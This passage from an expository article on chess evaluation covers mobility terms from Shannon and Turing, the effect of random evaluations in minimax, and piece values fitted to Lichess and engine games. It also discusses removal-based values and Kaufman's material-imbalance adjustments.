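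The statistical link has held up in a much larger sample of 60,177 positions from grandmaster games, which Hartmann analysed in *The Notion of Mobility, and the Work of De Groot and Slater*. He noted that writers variously count legal moves, all moves including those that leave the king in check, squares attacked, or distinct squares attacked. These counts are highly correlated, so the choice between them probably matters little for the overall pattern.

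### Turing's square roots

By the time of this exchange, Turing had already put a mobility term, different from Shannon's, into a chess program. He and David Champernowne wrote the program in 1948 for a computer that didn't exist yet, and Turing carried out its instructions with pencil and paper. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) lists its rules. Each queen, rook, bishop and knight adds the square root of the number of moves it can make, with a capture counting as two moves.

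The square root gives *diminishing returns*, meaning that each extra move adds less than the one before. A piece's first move adds 1 point, its second 0.41 and its thirteenth 0.14. This makes sense because a player can make only one move at a time. A rook with no moves does almost nothing, so its first move is a large improvement, while a queen with a dozen moves will seldom need another. Under Turing's rule, freeing a trapped rook by one square is worth as much as raising a queen's count from 9 moves to 16. Shannon's formula would value the queen's gain at seven times the rook's.

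Friedel and Kasparov work through an example from a game Turing played against his colleague Alick Glennie. On move 4, White moves a knight from g1 to f3.

| Piece | Moves before | Moves after | Square root before | Square root after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 6 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Knight | 3 | 5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Rook | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **9** | **4.2** | **5.0** |

The three pieces have nine moves in total both before and after the knight move, so a plain count shows no improvement. Turing's rule gives a gain of 0.8, mostly because the rook can now move. (Friedel and Kasparov count the knight's possible capture of a pawn once, but the rule requires counting it twice, which raises the gain to 1.0.) Most players would agree that the knight move improves White's position, and a rule that rewards spreading mobility among the pieces comes closer to what they mean by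 development.

Turing treated open lines around the king as a weakness. He imagined a queen on the king's square, took the square root of the number of moves it would have, and subtracted the result from the score. If this rule is applied strictly, White's best first move is to advance the king's pawn one square. The usual two-square advance scores 0.2 more for the pawn but loses 0.4 in king safety. Turing played the two-square advance anyway, probably because he never calculated the alternative.

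The program lost to Glennie when its queen took a pawn and Black's rook pinned the queen against the king. The game is a weak test of the mobility rule, because the blunder was a failure to look ahead and about ten of the moves Turing recorded differ from those in modern reconstructions.

### Counting the queen twice

Any formula that adds mobility to fixed piece values counts some mobility twice, because the piece values already partly reflect it. If White loses a queen, Shannon's formula subtracts 9 pawns for the piece and 0.1 for each move it could have made. On a board with 70% of its squares empty, a queen attacks about 14 squares on average. If half of the pieces in its way are White's, it can legally move to about 12 of those squares, so losing it lowers White's score by 10.2 pawns in total. The same calculation gives these totals for the other pieces, assuming one move for a pawn.

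| Piece | Fixed value | Typical moves | Added by mobility | Effective value | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10% |
| Knight | 3 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 15% |
| Bishop | 3 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 17% |
| Rook | 5 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 14% |
| Queen | 9 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 10.2 | 13% |

Counting mobility twice is fairly harmless for ordinary exchanges. The fixed values already rise roughly in line with mobility, so the second count raises the values of all the pieces by similar percentages. A queen for a rook, a bishop and a pawn is an even trade on the fixed values, and it stays within a tenth of a pawn of even with mobility added. The larger pieces gain slightly in value relative to the pawns, and every piece gains relative to terms such as Shannon's half-pawn penalty for a weak pawn.

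Later hand-written evaluations commonly avoided the problem by scoring how far a piece's mobility departs from its usual level. If a piece has fixed value $v$, usual mobility $\bar m$ and $m$ moves in the current position, and each move has weight $w$, the piece is worth

$$
v + w\,(m-\bar m) = (v - w\bar m) + w\,m .
$$

A queen with 12 moves is then worth 9, one with 3 moves is worth 8.1, and one with 20 is worth 9.8. The right-hand side shows that this is Shannon's method with a smaller fixed value for the queen, 7.8 instead of 9. So double counting is a problem for programmers who take piece values from a chess manual and then add mobility on top. It largely disappears if they fit both sets of weights together, because the fit lowers the fixed values to compensate. The fitted weights can still be hard to interpret, since a queen's fixed weight no longer equals what a queen is worth. Chessprogramming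 Wiki's *Evaluation* notes more generally that hidden dependencies between terms make an evaluation hard to maintain.

Material and mobility may be enough for a simple program. According to *Engine descriptions*, a modern version of Shannon's program uses only these two by default, because his pawn terms take a long time to compute and don't improve the results much. The source gives no match results to support this judgement.

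### Sensible play from random scores

Beal and Smith (1994) found that a program can benefit from mobility without counting moves. In *Random Evaluations in Chess*, they replaced the evaluation function with a random number generator, so the score of each position at the end of the search contained no information about chess. The program played at random when it searched one half-move ahead, but its play rapidly became stronger as the search grew deeper.

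Deeper searches also reach more checkmates, which could have explained the improvement. Levene and Fenner explain in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* that, to rule this out, Beal and Smith let the program with the shallower search recognise finished games as far ahead as its opponent could.

The improvement comes from choosing the best of several random numbers. Suppose each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a player picks the highest of $n$ scores. The highest is below $x$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability $x^n$. Its average is therefore

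$$
\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = 1-\frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}.
$$

White can expect a best score of 0.952 with 20 moves and 0.968 with 30. Black picks the lowest score, which averages $\frac{1}{n+1}$ with $n$ moves, or 0.048 with 20 and 0.032 with 30. Both players do better with more choice, so minimax search returns higher scores for positions where White has many moves and Black has few.

The differences are small, but minimax depends only on which score is higher. In a search of two half-moves where one white move leaves Black 20 replies and another leaves 30, the lowest of the 50 scores is equally likely to belong to any reply. So 60% of the time, it follows the second move and White chooses the first. If the first move gives check and leaves only 4 replies, White chooses it 88% of the time. At three half-moves, the number of moves White will have next turn also begins to matter.

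Mobility alone therefore favors keeping material, even though the program has no piece values. A queen, for example, provides extra moves at every later turn, and each one is another chance of a high score.

In *An Answer* (Kaindl and Beal, 1994), a letter published with a question from Hermann Kaindl, Beal pointed out that random scores respond to the number of moves at every level of the search, while an ordinary mobility term counts them only at the end. He suspected that random scores might do better than a direct count in very deep searches, but had not tested this. He also expected the effect to fail in Go unless the score included captured stones, because both players can place a stone on almost any empty point and so have nearly the same number of moves.

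Levene and Fenner proved part of the explanation. If one move leaves the opponent no more choices than another move at every later turn, and leaves the player no fewer, minimax with random scores is at least as likely to choose it, and strictly more likely if any of the numbers differ. The proof assumes that all positions at the same depth after a given move offer the same number of choices, which is only roughly true of real games. It also doesn't show that the move giving the player greater relative mobility is better. That depends on the game. In Othello, for example, mobility matters, and players deliberately restrict their opponents' choices.

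Most pairs of moves don't fit the theorem, because one of the two moves gives both players more choices. Levene and Fenner (2023), in *The phenomenon of decision oscillation*, studied a simple case in which each move leads to a tree with its own constant number of choices for both sides. They found that the move minimax favours can switch as the search depth alternates between odd and even. Random scores are thus a noisy and sometimes erratic measure of mobility.

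Even so, the effect can be strong enough to be a nuisance. In the 2010 forum thread *Questions for the Stockfish team*, bob, who wrote the program Crafty, estimated that it played at about 1800 Elo with random scores, the level of a good club player. He had noticed because a user complained that Crafty's weakest setting was much too strong. When he cut the range from a hundred possible scores to ten, the play got weaker. This fits the explanation, because with ten scores the best of 20 moves gets the top score 88% of the time and the best of 40 gets it 99% of the time, so the search can hardly distinguish a position with 20 moves from one with 40. His rating is only an informal estimate, and Crafty's search could still detect checkmates and draws.

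### Moves that are not worth having

A winning move and a pointless one add the same amount to a move count. For example, a harmless check may cut the opponent's legal moves from 30 to 4, which is a gain of 2.6 pawns by Shannon's weights, but the effect lasts for a single move. In the discussion of Slater's paper, Jack Good said he thought mobility could be enough for judging quiet positions, but only if the program first searched all the forcing lines.

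Early queen moves are another example. Suppose each player begins by advancing the king's pawn two squares. White can now bring the queen out to h5, which most teachers discourage, or develop a knight to f3, the usual move. In both cases, Black defends the attacked pawn with a knight on c6. The next table shows how many legal moves each side would have if it were that side's turn.

| White's second move | White's moves | Black's moves | Shannon's mobility term |
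|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | 39 | 28 | +1.1 |
| Knight to f3 | 27 | 31 | −0.4 |

Shannon's formula rates the queen move a pawn and a half higher than the knight move, because the knight blocks White's own queen and a pawn, while the queen has 13 moves on h5 instead of the 4 it had on its starting square. Turing's square-root formula also favors the queen move. With captures counted twice, the queen move raises the queen's term by 2.0, while the knight move raises the terms for the knight, rook and queen by a total of 0.7.

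One remedy is to count only safe squares, where the opponent can't win the piece. Of the queen's 13 moves from h5, 7 would lose it, including captures of three guarded pawns. That leaves 6 safe moves, so coming out has gained the queen 2 moves instead of 9. But the safe count is still higher after the queen move than after the knight move, because the knight on f3 has only one safe move, back to g1. Neither count includes the time White will lose when Black brings out the other knight and attacks the queen.

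## Estimating the best fixed values from game results

Shannon guessed his weights, but researchers with a large collection of games don't need to guess. They can record which pieces each side had at some point in each game and who won, then look for the piece values that best predict the results.

### The logistic model

The usual method is *logistic regression*. If White's chance of winning is $p$, White's odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The model assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the differences in piece counts:

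$$
\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_P\,\Delta P + \beta_N\,\Delta N + \beta_B\,\Delta B + \beta_R\,\Delta R + \beta_Q\,\Delta Q .
$$

$\Delta$ is again White's count minus Black's, and $\beta_0$ is White's advantage from moving first. The model uses the logarithm of the odds because it can take any value, as a weighted sum can, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Each extra piece then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If one extra pawn raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, a second raises them to 2.25, so White's chance goes from 50% to 60% and then to 69%.

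The fitting procedure picks the weights that make the recorded results most probable. If draws count as half a win and half a loss, $p$ is an expected score. The fitted weights make a knight worth $\beta_N/\beta_P$ pawns. The king gets no weight because both sides always have one. The tanh curve that Tomašev and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero's games is the same logistic curve, rescaled to run from −1 to +1.

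Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, claimed the first use of logistic regression in game playing. He applied it to Othello, using patterns of discs along the board's lines and two measures of mobility as features. He wanted scores from the opening and the endgame to be comparable, so he made both express a chance of winning. Lee and Mahajan had already estimated winning chances in Othello in 1988, but with a quadratic formula that assumes the features are normally distributed. Logistic regression doesn't assume this, so it also suits features that take only a few values, such as piece counts. In 200 games with equal thinking time, the logistic version of Buro's program Logistello scored 61.8% against the quadratic version, which needed about 50% more time to play equally well.

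### Four million Lichess games

Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, fitted the model to games people played on Lichess in 2013 and 2014. He kept games in which each player was rated at least 1200, had at least five minutes on the clock, and had played at least 50 games in the previous six months. After removing very short, very long and otherwise unusual games, he had about four million left and took one position at random from each.

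Stronger players tend to win both material and games, so Pav added the difference in the players' ratings to the sum. He also added a term for whose turn it is. On the rating scale, a lead of 400 points is supposed to multiply the odds of winning by ten. He expressed the piece weights in the same units, so if the terms add up to $s$ points, White's odds of winning are $10^{s/400}$.

| Piece | Weight, all positions | Weight, no capture on the next move | Value in pawns | Expected score with one extra |
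|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 60.1 | 67.6 | 1 | 60% |
| Knight | 147 | 195 | 2.9 | 75% |
| Bishop | 168 | 214 | 3.2 | 77% |
| Rook | 248 | 311 | 4.6 | 86% |
| Queen | 479 | 650 | 9.6 | 98% |

The last two columns use the weights from positions with no capture on the next move. The expected scores leave out the first-move advantage and the effect of whose turn it is.

In the endgame that illustrated Shannon's formula, White has a rook and three pawns against a bishop and four pawns. The material contributes $311 - 214 - 67.6 = 29.4$ points. Playing White adds 14.4 and having the move adds 3.2, for a total of 47. White's odds are then $10^{47/400} = 1.31$, an expected score of 57%. The rating difference has a weight of 0.94, so if Black is rated 50 points higher, that subtracts $0.94\times 50 = 47$ points and makes the game even. White's material lead is worth less than half a pawn on Pav's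 weights, compared with a full pawn on the customary values.

Ratings are only estimates of skill, and random errors in them make skill look less important than it is. With perfect ratings, the weight on the rating difference should be 1, but Pav got 0.853 from a fit on ratings alone. To correct for this, he added more random error to the ratings, measured how the weights changed as the error grew, and extended the trend back to zero error. In simulated games with a known knight weight of 45, the method estimated it at 45.1. On the real games, it raised the rating weight from 0.80 to 0.94 but changed the piece weights by less than 3%.

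The choice of positions mattered far more, because some random positions come from the middle of an exchange. When Pav dropped every position in which the next move was a capture, about a quarter of them, the pawn's weight rose by 12% and the queen's by 36%. Dropping positions with a capture one half-move later as well made little further difference. The knight's 95% confidence interval is only 193 to 196, yet its weight is 147 if the capture positions are kept. Pav concluded that such intervals are somewhat misleading and mostly omitted them.

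Exchanges distort the weights of larger pieces more. Suppose that half of the positions with an extra queen come from the middle of a queen trade and are really even. The expected score is then the average of 98% and 50%, or 74%, which corresponds to a weight of about 180 points instead of 650. The same mixture lowers the pawn's weight from 68 to about 33. The exchanges alone therefore reduce the queen's estimated value from 9.6 pawns to 5.4.

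This may partly explain an odd result in Bååth's *Big Data and Chess* (2015). He fitted a similar model to a million positions from master games, without removing captures or adjusting for ratings, and found that a queen was worth only about four pawns. When he set the knight to 3 instead of the pawn to 1, the other pieces matched the customary values and only the pawn looked too valuable. A colleague suggested that strong players are good at turning an extra pawn into a win. Masters also seldom lose a queen for nothing, so many positions with an extra queen probably came from trades.

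Pav's weights also change during the game. These come from separate fits with extra terms for passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop from promoting.

| Half-moves played | Pawn | Knight | Rook | Queen | Queen in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 22.9 | 97 | 174 | 379 | 16.6 |
| 50–59 | 69.4 | 217 | 339 | 700 | 10.1 |
| 90–99 | 91.9 | 262 | 429 | 778 | 8.5 |

Every piece is worth more late in the game, but the pawn gains the most. The later rows include only games that lasted that long, so they don't show how values change over a typical game.

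In Chess 960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled order, Pav found values of 2.7 for the knight, 3.0 for the bishop, 4.2 for the rook and 8.7 for the queen.

### Games between engines

Piece values estimated from engine games are within about a third of a pawn of Pav's values from human games. *Finding the value of pieces*, an article on Lichess, uses 100,000 positions from games by the chess engine Fairy-Stockfish. With positions directly after a capture or promotion left out, the estimates are 9.82 for the queen, 4.93 for the rook, 3.28 for the bishop and 3.16 for the knight.

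Estimating piece values from engine games could be circular, because the engines may already have piece values built in. *Comments on piece values*, a follow-up by the same author, answers that the fit uses only the results, so an engine that overvalued a piece would make bad trades and lose. As a test, the author ran the fit on games played by a version of Stockfish that used random scores instead of its evaluation. The fit gave 5.09 for the queen, 3.56 for the rook, 2.18 for the bishop and 1.83 for the knight, which is at least the right order. The answer is only partly convincing, because an engine's evaluation still influences which trades it makes and therefore which positions are in the sample.

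The second decimal place of these estimates means little. When the author doubled the data to 200,000 positions and split it by the number of pieces on the board, the rook was worth 4.01 with more than 16 pieces and 4.65 with 16 or fewer, both below the original 4.93. The follow-up interprets the difference as a sign that rooks gain value towards the endgame. The author then added 200,000 positions from games in which a piece that moves like a king replaced one of each side's bishops or knights. With the merged data, the two figures were 4.57 and 4.61, so most of the gain disappeared. Positions from one game also share a result, so 100,000 positions contain less information than 100,000 games would. University at Buffalo's *Value and Points Expectation* (2025) notes the same problem in other chess data. Pav avoided it by taking one position per game.

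Pav's own engine experiment gave a very different scale. He removed one or two pieces from the starting position and had Stockfish play both sides at several strengths, searching at most seven half-moves ahead. The next table compares the weights from 461,000 such games with those from the earliest stage of the Lichess games.

| Source of the weights | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
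| Lichess, half-moves 10–19 | 23 | 97 | 112 | 174 | 379 |
| Stockfish, pieces missing from the start | 93 | 250 | 274 | 333 | 460 |

The pawn's weight is four times as large in the Stockfish games as in the Lichess games, but the queen's is only a fifth larger. In the Stockfish games, a knight is worth 2.7 pawns, a bishop 2.9, a rook 3.6 and a queen 4.9. *PAWN* (2026), which also removes pieces but measures the change in Stockfish's score, gives the queen a similarly low value of 5.14. Pav left the cause of the difference between the two sets of games open. He suggested that the Lichess sample might still contain unfinished exchanges or be unrepresentative in some other way, or that Stockfish might make better use of extra material.

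### Games with other aims

In Antichess, players must capture whenever they can, and a player wins by losing all their pieces or having no legal move. The king can be captured like any other piece. Pav's fit gave −49 for a pawn, −38 for a knight, −58 for a bishop, −51 for a rook, −67 for a queen and +2 for a king. The method produced negative values without modification because it fits the values to which side won, however the game defines winning. Having the move was also a handicap, at −54 points.

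Some of these averages combine negative values early in the game with positive values later. An extra rook is worth −80 points after 10 to 19 half-moves, which lowers the player's expected score to 39%, but +98 points after 90 to 99 half-moves, which raises it to 64%. Bishops go from −68 to +21, while knights stay negative throughout. A program that gave the rook its average value of −51 would therefore try to lose its rooks in long games, when they are an asset.

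Piece values quoted in pawns don't show how much material affects the result of a game. Material matters much less in Atomic chess, where a capture blows up the capturing piece and any pieces except pawns on the squares around it. The queen is worth about 10 pawns there, much as in ordinary chess, but its weight is only 222 points, so an extra queen gives an expected score of 78%, compared with 98% in ordinary chess.

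### Prediction and cause

A program deciding whether to win a knight needs to know how much the knight would improve its chances. The fitted weight instead measures how well players with an extra knight have usually done. In the fits reported in *Comments on piece values*, for example, having the move is worth only a hundredth of a pawn. The turn changes hands constantly and so adds little to a prediction from material, which means the small weight doesn't show that a move is nearly worthless.

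Skill is one reason the two answers differ. Kaufman, a grandmaster, adjusted for it in 1999 by comparing players' performance with their ratings in nearly 300,000 games between strong players. Pav's rating term makes the same adjustment, but no rating captures how well someone is playing that day. A better position also often lets a player win material, and both then help the player win the game. The fit therefore attributes some of the position's effect to the material, much as in Turing's example of the successful men and their laundry. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), which compares results in about nine million Lichess games with what the ratings predict, warns that such an adjustment doesn't account for which players reach a given position.

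Sacrifices, by contrast, lower the estimated weights. Players who give up material on purpose usually get something for it, such as an attack or faster development, so the missing piece looks less important than it is. This may explain part of the gap between 23 and 93 points for an early pawn, since many well-known openings offer a pawn. Chess 960, where players can't rely on memorised openings, gives this explanation some support. An early pawn is worth 47 points there, twice as much as in ordinary chess. Pav had expected lower values in Chess 960, and he warns that differences in the estimated rating error might explain the result.

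Buro found a related problem with expert games. Good players all try to maximise the features they know to be important, so those features hardly differ between the two sides, and fitting values to expert games gives them too little weight. He instead used about 60,000 games between early versions of Logistello and another program, starting from every possible seven-move opening, most of which were unbalanced. The programs had only five to ten minutes per game and sometimes blundered. Buro wanted those blunders because he couldn't estimate the value of a corner in Othello without them. Mistakes late in a game could still give earlier positions the wrong label, so he had the programs solve the games from 20 moves before the end and corrected obvious errors with longer searches.

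The weights also depend on how strong the players are. Regan's *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018) plots results against engine scores for players rated about 2000. A one-pawn lead in the engine's score gives them an expected score of about 70%, as much as 150 rating points would. The stronger the players, the more the same lead raises their expected score. Pav's pawn is worth only 68 rating points, but he counted pawns on the board, while an engine's score of +1 already allows for compensation.

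The ratios between piece values also vary from player to player. Ajedrecista (2015), a member of a computer chess forum, ran a fitting program by Vladimir Medvedev separately on the games of each of 234 leading players. A knight was worth 2.02 pawns in Akopian's games and 2.73 in Alekseev's, and a queen was worth 7.10 in Alekhine's and 8.57 in Alburt's. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each fit used at most a few thousand games.

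Playing strength is the most direct test of whether fitted values help a program choose moves. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Point Value by Regression Analysis*, one of Medvedev's test versions scored better than the basic version of his program, but he thought it was too early to claim an improvement because the margin of error was several tens of rating points.

### Positions with the same pieces

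More games and better filters can make the average value of a rook more accurate, but a sum of fixed values will still give the same score to any two positions with the same pieces, whatever the values are. In an extreme example from antichess, a computer search by Watkins proved that White wins by advancing the king's pawn one square on the first move, while advancing the queen's pawn one square is an easy win for Black. Both moves leave all 32 pieces on the board with Black to play, so any set of piece values scores them equally.

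The only remedy is to add terms for where the pieces stand. When Pav added passed pawns to his model for ordinary chess, the basic value of a pawn fell from 68 points to 56, and a passed pawn one step from promotion was worth another 140, for a total of 196, almost the same as a knight's 195. The original 68 was an average over pawns of very different worth. A formula that values them separately is no longer a sum of fixed piece values.

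## What a fixed value leaves out in a given position

A passed pawn about to promote can be worth as much as a knight, and the value of other pieces also depends on their surroundings. One can measure this variation directly by removing a piece from the board and seeing how much an engine's score changes.

### Removing one piece

Let $E(P)$ be the engine's score for a position $P$, and let $P\setminus x$ be the same position without the piece $x$. The piece's value by removal is

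$$
v_x = E(P) - E(P\setminus x).
$$

Black's pieces normally get negative values, but the figures below leave out the sign. A king has no value of this kind, because chess has no positions without one. Some other pieces can't be valued either, because if they were removed, the player who has just moved would be in check.

In the April 2026 study *PAWN*, four researchers at Arizona State University applied this definition to 533,540 positions from slow games that grandmaster-level players played in 2023. Scores from Stockfish 17, searching to depth 20, gave about 12.3 million piece values. The researchers then trained neural networks to predict these values without running Stockfish, and tested them on other games from the same collection.

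A network given only a piece's type, colour and square was wrong by 78 centipawns on average. Making it larger reduced the average error by less than one centipawn. When the researchers gave it a summary of the whole board, the error fell to 65, a reduction of 16%. On a second collection, from Magnus Carlsen's games at all speeds, the error fell from 83 to 73.

Removing a typical pawn changed Stockfish's score by 154 centipawns, so an error of 78 centipawns is about half a pawn here. Pawns make up 59% of the values, so the average error mostly reflects errors on pawns. A single value per piece type ignores even the square the piece stands on, so its average error could hardly be lower than 78 centipawns.

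The 16% reduction is only the part of the error that one network learned to predict. Nearly all of the 78-centipawn error must come from the rest of the board, because Stockfish calculates each value from the position alone, so a perfect predictor that saw the position would make almost no error. The network wasn't told whose turn it was, which affects every score. On the other hand, 6 to 8% of the test positions also occurred in training, mostly because games share openings, and this may have made the network look more accurate than it is.

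A fixed value misses the difference between two positions that each have a black bishop on g7. In the first, White's pawns on d4, e5 and f4 shut the bishop in, and the network given the whole board valued it at 453 centipawns. In the second, the bishop supports an attack on c3 along an open diagonal, and the same network valued it at 950. The network not given the board valued it at 539 in both positions. These values are predictions, not Stockfish's own scores, but most players would agree that the second bishop is much better.

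Valuing a piece by removing it also has a weakness, because the removal changes what the other pieces are worth. In another of the study's positions, White's pawns on a2 and h2 got much lower values than White's other pawns. Each stands in front of a rook, so removing it opens a file for the rook, which offsets part of the loss. The study also uses one engine's scores as the truth, and another engine or another version of Stockfish might value the same pieces differently.

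### Scores tied to winning chances

Dividing each type's median value by the pawn's 154 centipawns gives 3.29 for the knight, 3.54 for the bishop, 3.77 for the rook and 5.14 for the queen. The knight and bishop are close to other estimates, but the rook and queen are far too low. The researchers suspect that Stockfish's scale is the cause. Its scores are tied to the chance of winning, which is already small for a player who is a knight down, so losing more material lowers the score only a little.

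*On The Value of Chess Squares* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) converts a lead of $c$ pawns into a winning chance of $1/(1+10^{-c/4})$. The next table uses this formula to show how strong the effect could be when one piece, counted at its customary value, is removed from an even position.

| Missing piece | Winning chance left | Loss in percentage points | Loss relative to a pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
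| Pawn | 36.0% | 14.0 | 1.0 |
| Knight or bishop | 15.1% | 34.9 | 2.5 |
| Rook | 5.3% | 44.7 | 3.2 |
| Queen | 0.6% | 49.4 | 3.5 |

If the engine reported winning chances directly, a queen would appear to be worth only 3.5 pawns. The explanation looks plausible because the study's rook and queen values lie between those in the last column and the usual 5 and 9.

Stockfish doesn't report winning chances directly, though. Its search produces an internal score $v$, and its developers fit a curve to the results of its games:

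$$
\text{chance of winning} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(a-v)/b}},
\qquad
\text{displayed score} = \frac{v}{a}.
$$

When $v$ equals $a$, the displayed score is 1.0, which in Stockfish means a 50% chance of winning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on how much material is left. *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* explains that material is counted by adding up both sides' pieces at 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9, for a total of 78 on a full board, so the calibration still uses the old fixed values. With 58 points left, the September 2026 fit on NextChessMove gives $a = 304$ and $b = 61$.

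| Displayed score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| +0.5 | 7.5% |
| +1.0 | 50% |
| +1.5 | 92.5% |
| +2.0 | 99.3% |

At a score of 0, nearly all the remaining chance is a draw.

Dividing every score by the same $a$ doesn't change the ratios between them. Removing a queen takes 9 points off the board, but that only raises $a$ from 304 to 307. These constants are for a later version than Stockfish 17, but a conversion of this form can't cut a queen's value nearly in half. Any flattening must already be present in the internal score. It could easily arise there, because a side with a lead of +2 wins 99.3% of games, so game results give almost no evidence of whether a hopeless position should score −5 or −9.

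The same calibration shows that an advantage is harder to convert late in the game. The internal score needed for a 50% chance of winning is 283 on a full board and 336, or 19% higher, when 20 points remain. Stockfish's developers had noted this earlier, remarking on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) that a score of +1 is more likely to win in the early middlegame than in the late endgame.

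### Pairs that help or get in each other's way

A piece's worth depends partly on which other pieces remain, wherever they stand, and a fixed value leaves this out. Kaufman studied this effect through *material imbalances*, positions in which the two sides have different sets of pieces. He required each imbalance to last for three full moves, to avoid counting unfinished exchanges, and required at least three pawns to be on the board and at least three to be off it. His basic values were 1 for a pawn, 3.25 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9.75 for a queen.

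The largest adjustment was for the *bishop pair*. Having both bishops is worth, on average, half a pawn more than the two bishops' individual values. An unpaired bishop and a knight differed in value by at most a fiftieth of a pawn, so the bishop's higher average value came entirely from positions where a player had both bishops.

Kaufman gave two explanations. The first is that a single bishop attacks squares of only one colour, so the opponent can keep pieces and pawns on the other colour. Two bishops cover both colours. The second is that two knights, or a knight and a bishop, can be redundant because they can guard the same squares, while two bishops never do. If redundancy were the main reason, a second knight should be worth noticeably less than the first. But Kaufman reported in 2018 that tests in the chess engines Rybka and Komodo had put the redundancy of knights at less than a hundredth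 of a pawn, so the first explanation looks stronger.

The same tests did find redundancy among rooks and queens. A game may have only one open file and time to bring only one major piece to it, so a second major piece is less useful. In Kaufman's games, a rook was worth about 1.5 pawns more than a knight or unpaired bishop when all the queens and rooks were on the board. Once the queens and a pair of rooks were off the board, the difference was slightly more than 2 pawns.

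These adjustments can outweigh a pawn. Beginners often give up a bishop and a knight on f7 for a rook and a pawn, which is 6 points for 6 on the customary scale. According to Kaufman, two minor pieces (bishops or knights) normally balance a rook and 1.5 pawns. The side with the rook needs 2 pawns if the opponent has the bishop pair, as Black does here, and 2.25 if, in addition, no other queens or rooks have left the board. White gets only one pawn with the rook, so in that case White ends up 1.25 pawns short.

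In a 1994 game against Alexei Shirov, Garry Kasparov sacrificed a rook for a knight. Under the customary values, this was a loss of 2 pawns, and Kaufman at first doubted that Kasparov's better-placed pieces could justify that loss. Kaufman later estimated that with the queens, the other rooks and most of the pawns still on the board, the loss was about 1.25 pawns, which made the sacrifice reasonable.

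### Pawns and the stage of the game

Rooks need files clear of pawns. Knights can jump over pawns, an advantage that matters less as the board empties. For each pawn a side has above five, Kaufman suggested adding 1/16 of a pawn to the value of each of its knights and subtracting 1/8 of a pawn from the value of each of its rooks. For each pawn below five, the signs are reversed. Some later summaries misprint the rook's figure as a quarter, but an archived Computer Chess Club post quoting the 1999 article also has an eighth.

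| Own pawns | Knight | Rook | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.44 | 4.63 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 5.00 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.50 | 2.50 |

This is in the same direction as the calculations of reach on a crowded board. The engine games gave weaker evidence that rooks gain value, but that test grouped positions by the total number of pieces, while Kaufman's explanation depends on pawns.

Grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili made money by offering bets in which he took a queen and eight pawns against two rooks and eight pawns, all on their starting squares. With no other pieces on the board, two rooks are normally worth nearly a pawn more than a queen, but the queen is much better in this position because every file is closed.

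Early and late positions differ in more than the number of pawns. A knight or bishop is worth about 3.25 pawns while other pieces remain, but a lone bishop against pawns is worth only about 2.5, and a lone knight even less. A lone bishop or knight can't win once its own side has no pawns left. A bishop can therefore lose value against pawns even as the emptier board gives it more squares.

### Adding pairs to the formula

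A program can include many of these effects by scoring pairs of pieces. Let $W_i$ be White's number of pieces of type $i$ and $B_i$ Black's. The plain material balance becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
E = {} & \sum_i v_i\,(W_i-B_i) + \sum_{i\le j} w_{ij}\,(W_{ij}-B_{ij}) \\
& + \sum_{i<j} u_{ij}\,(W_iB_j-B_iW_j).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first sum is the familiar one. In the second, $W_{ij}$ is the number of pairs White can form from one piece of type $i$ and one of type $j$, so two bishops make one pair, and two knights and eight pawns make sixteen knight-pawn pairs. The third sum covers pairs of opposing pieces. A Lichess forum post describes an engine's imbalance score with both kinds of pairs and traces the idea to Kaufman's article and earlier work by the researcher Mark Sturman.

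Kaufman's adjustments fit this form. The bishop pair gives $w_{BB} = \tfrac12$. For a knight and its own pawns,

$$
3.25 + \tfrac{1}{16}(P-5) = 2.94 + \tfrac{1}{16}P,
$$

so each knight has a basic value of 2.94 and each pair of a knight and a friendly pawn adds 1/16. Rewriting the rook's adjustment gives a basic value of 5.63 and a deduction of 1/8 for each friendly pawn. Chessprogramming wiki also lists penalties for a pair of rooks and a pair of knights. Its reason for the knights is that they do worse against a rook than other pairs of minor pieces do, which is a different matter from guarding the same squares.

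### Weaker pieces against stronger ones

A piece's value depends partly on which enemy pieces it faces, because a strong piece has to avoid weaker ones. If a knight attacks a queen, the queen normally has to move even if another piece guards it, because trading a queen for a knight loses material. A queen that attacks a guarded knight poses no such threat. Stronger pieces therefore lose some of their surplus value when weaker enemy pieces are around, which Betza called the *levelling effect*.

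In one striking case, three queens face seven knights, and each side also has a king and eight pawns. The customary values put the queens ahead by 27 to 21, but H. G. Muller, who programs chess engines and designs variants, reported that the queens lose more often than not. In *Charge of the Light Brigade*, Muller (2015) explains this by imagining three boards, each with one queen and three knights in balance. If all the pieces then move onto one board, each queen has to avoid squares attacked by any of nine knights instead of three. The knights face hardly any new danger, because they can guard one another.

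In earlier engine tests, Muller (2010) found that six knights were about equal to three queens and that the queens had virtually no chance against seven. Most engines scored the losing queens as 5 to 8 pawns ahead and played the position badly. To make an engine handle the knights well, he had to raise the knight's value from 3 to 5 while keeping the queen at 9.5.

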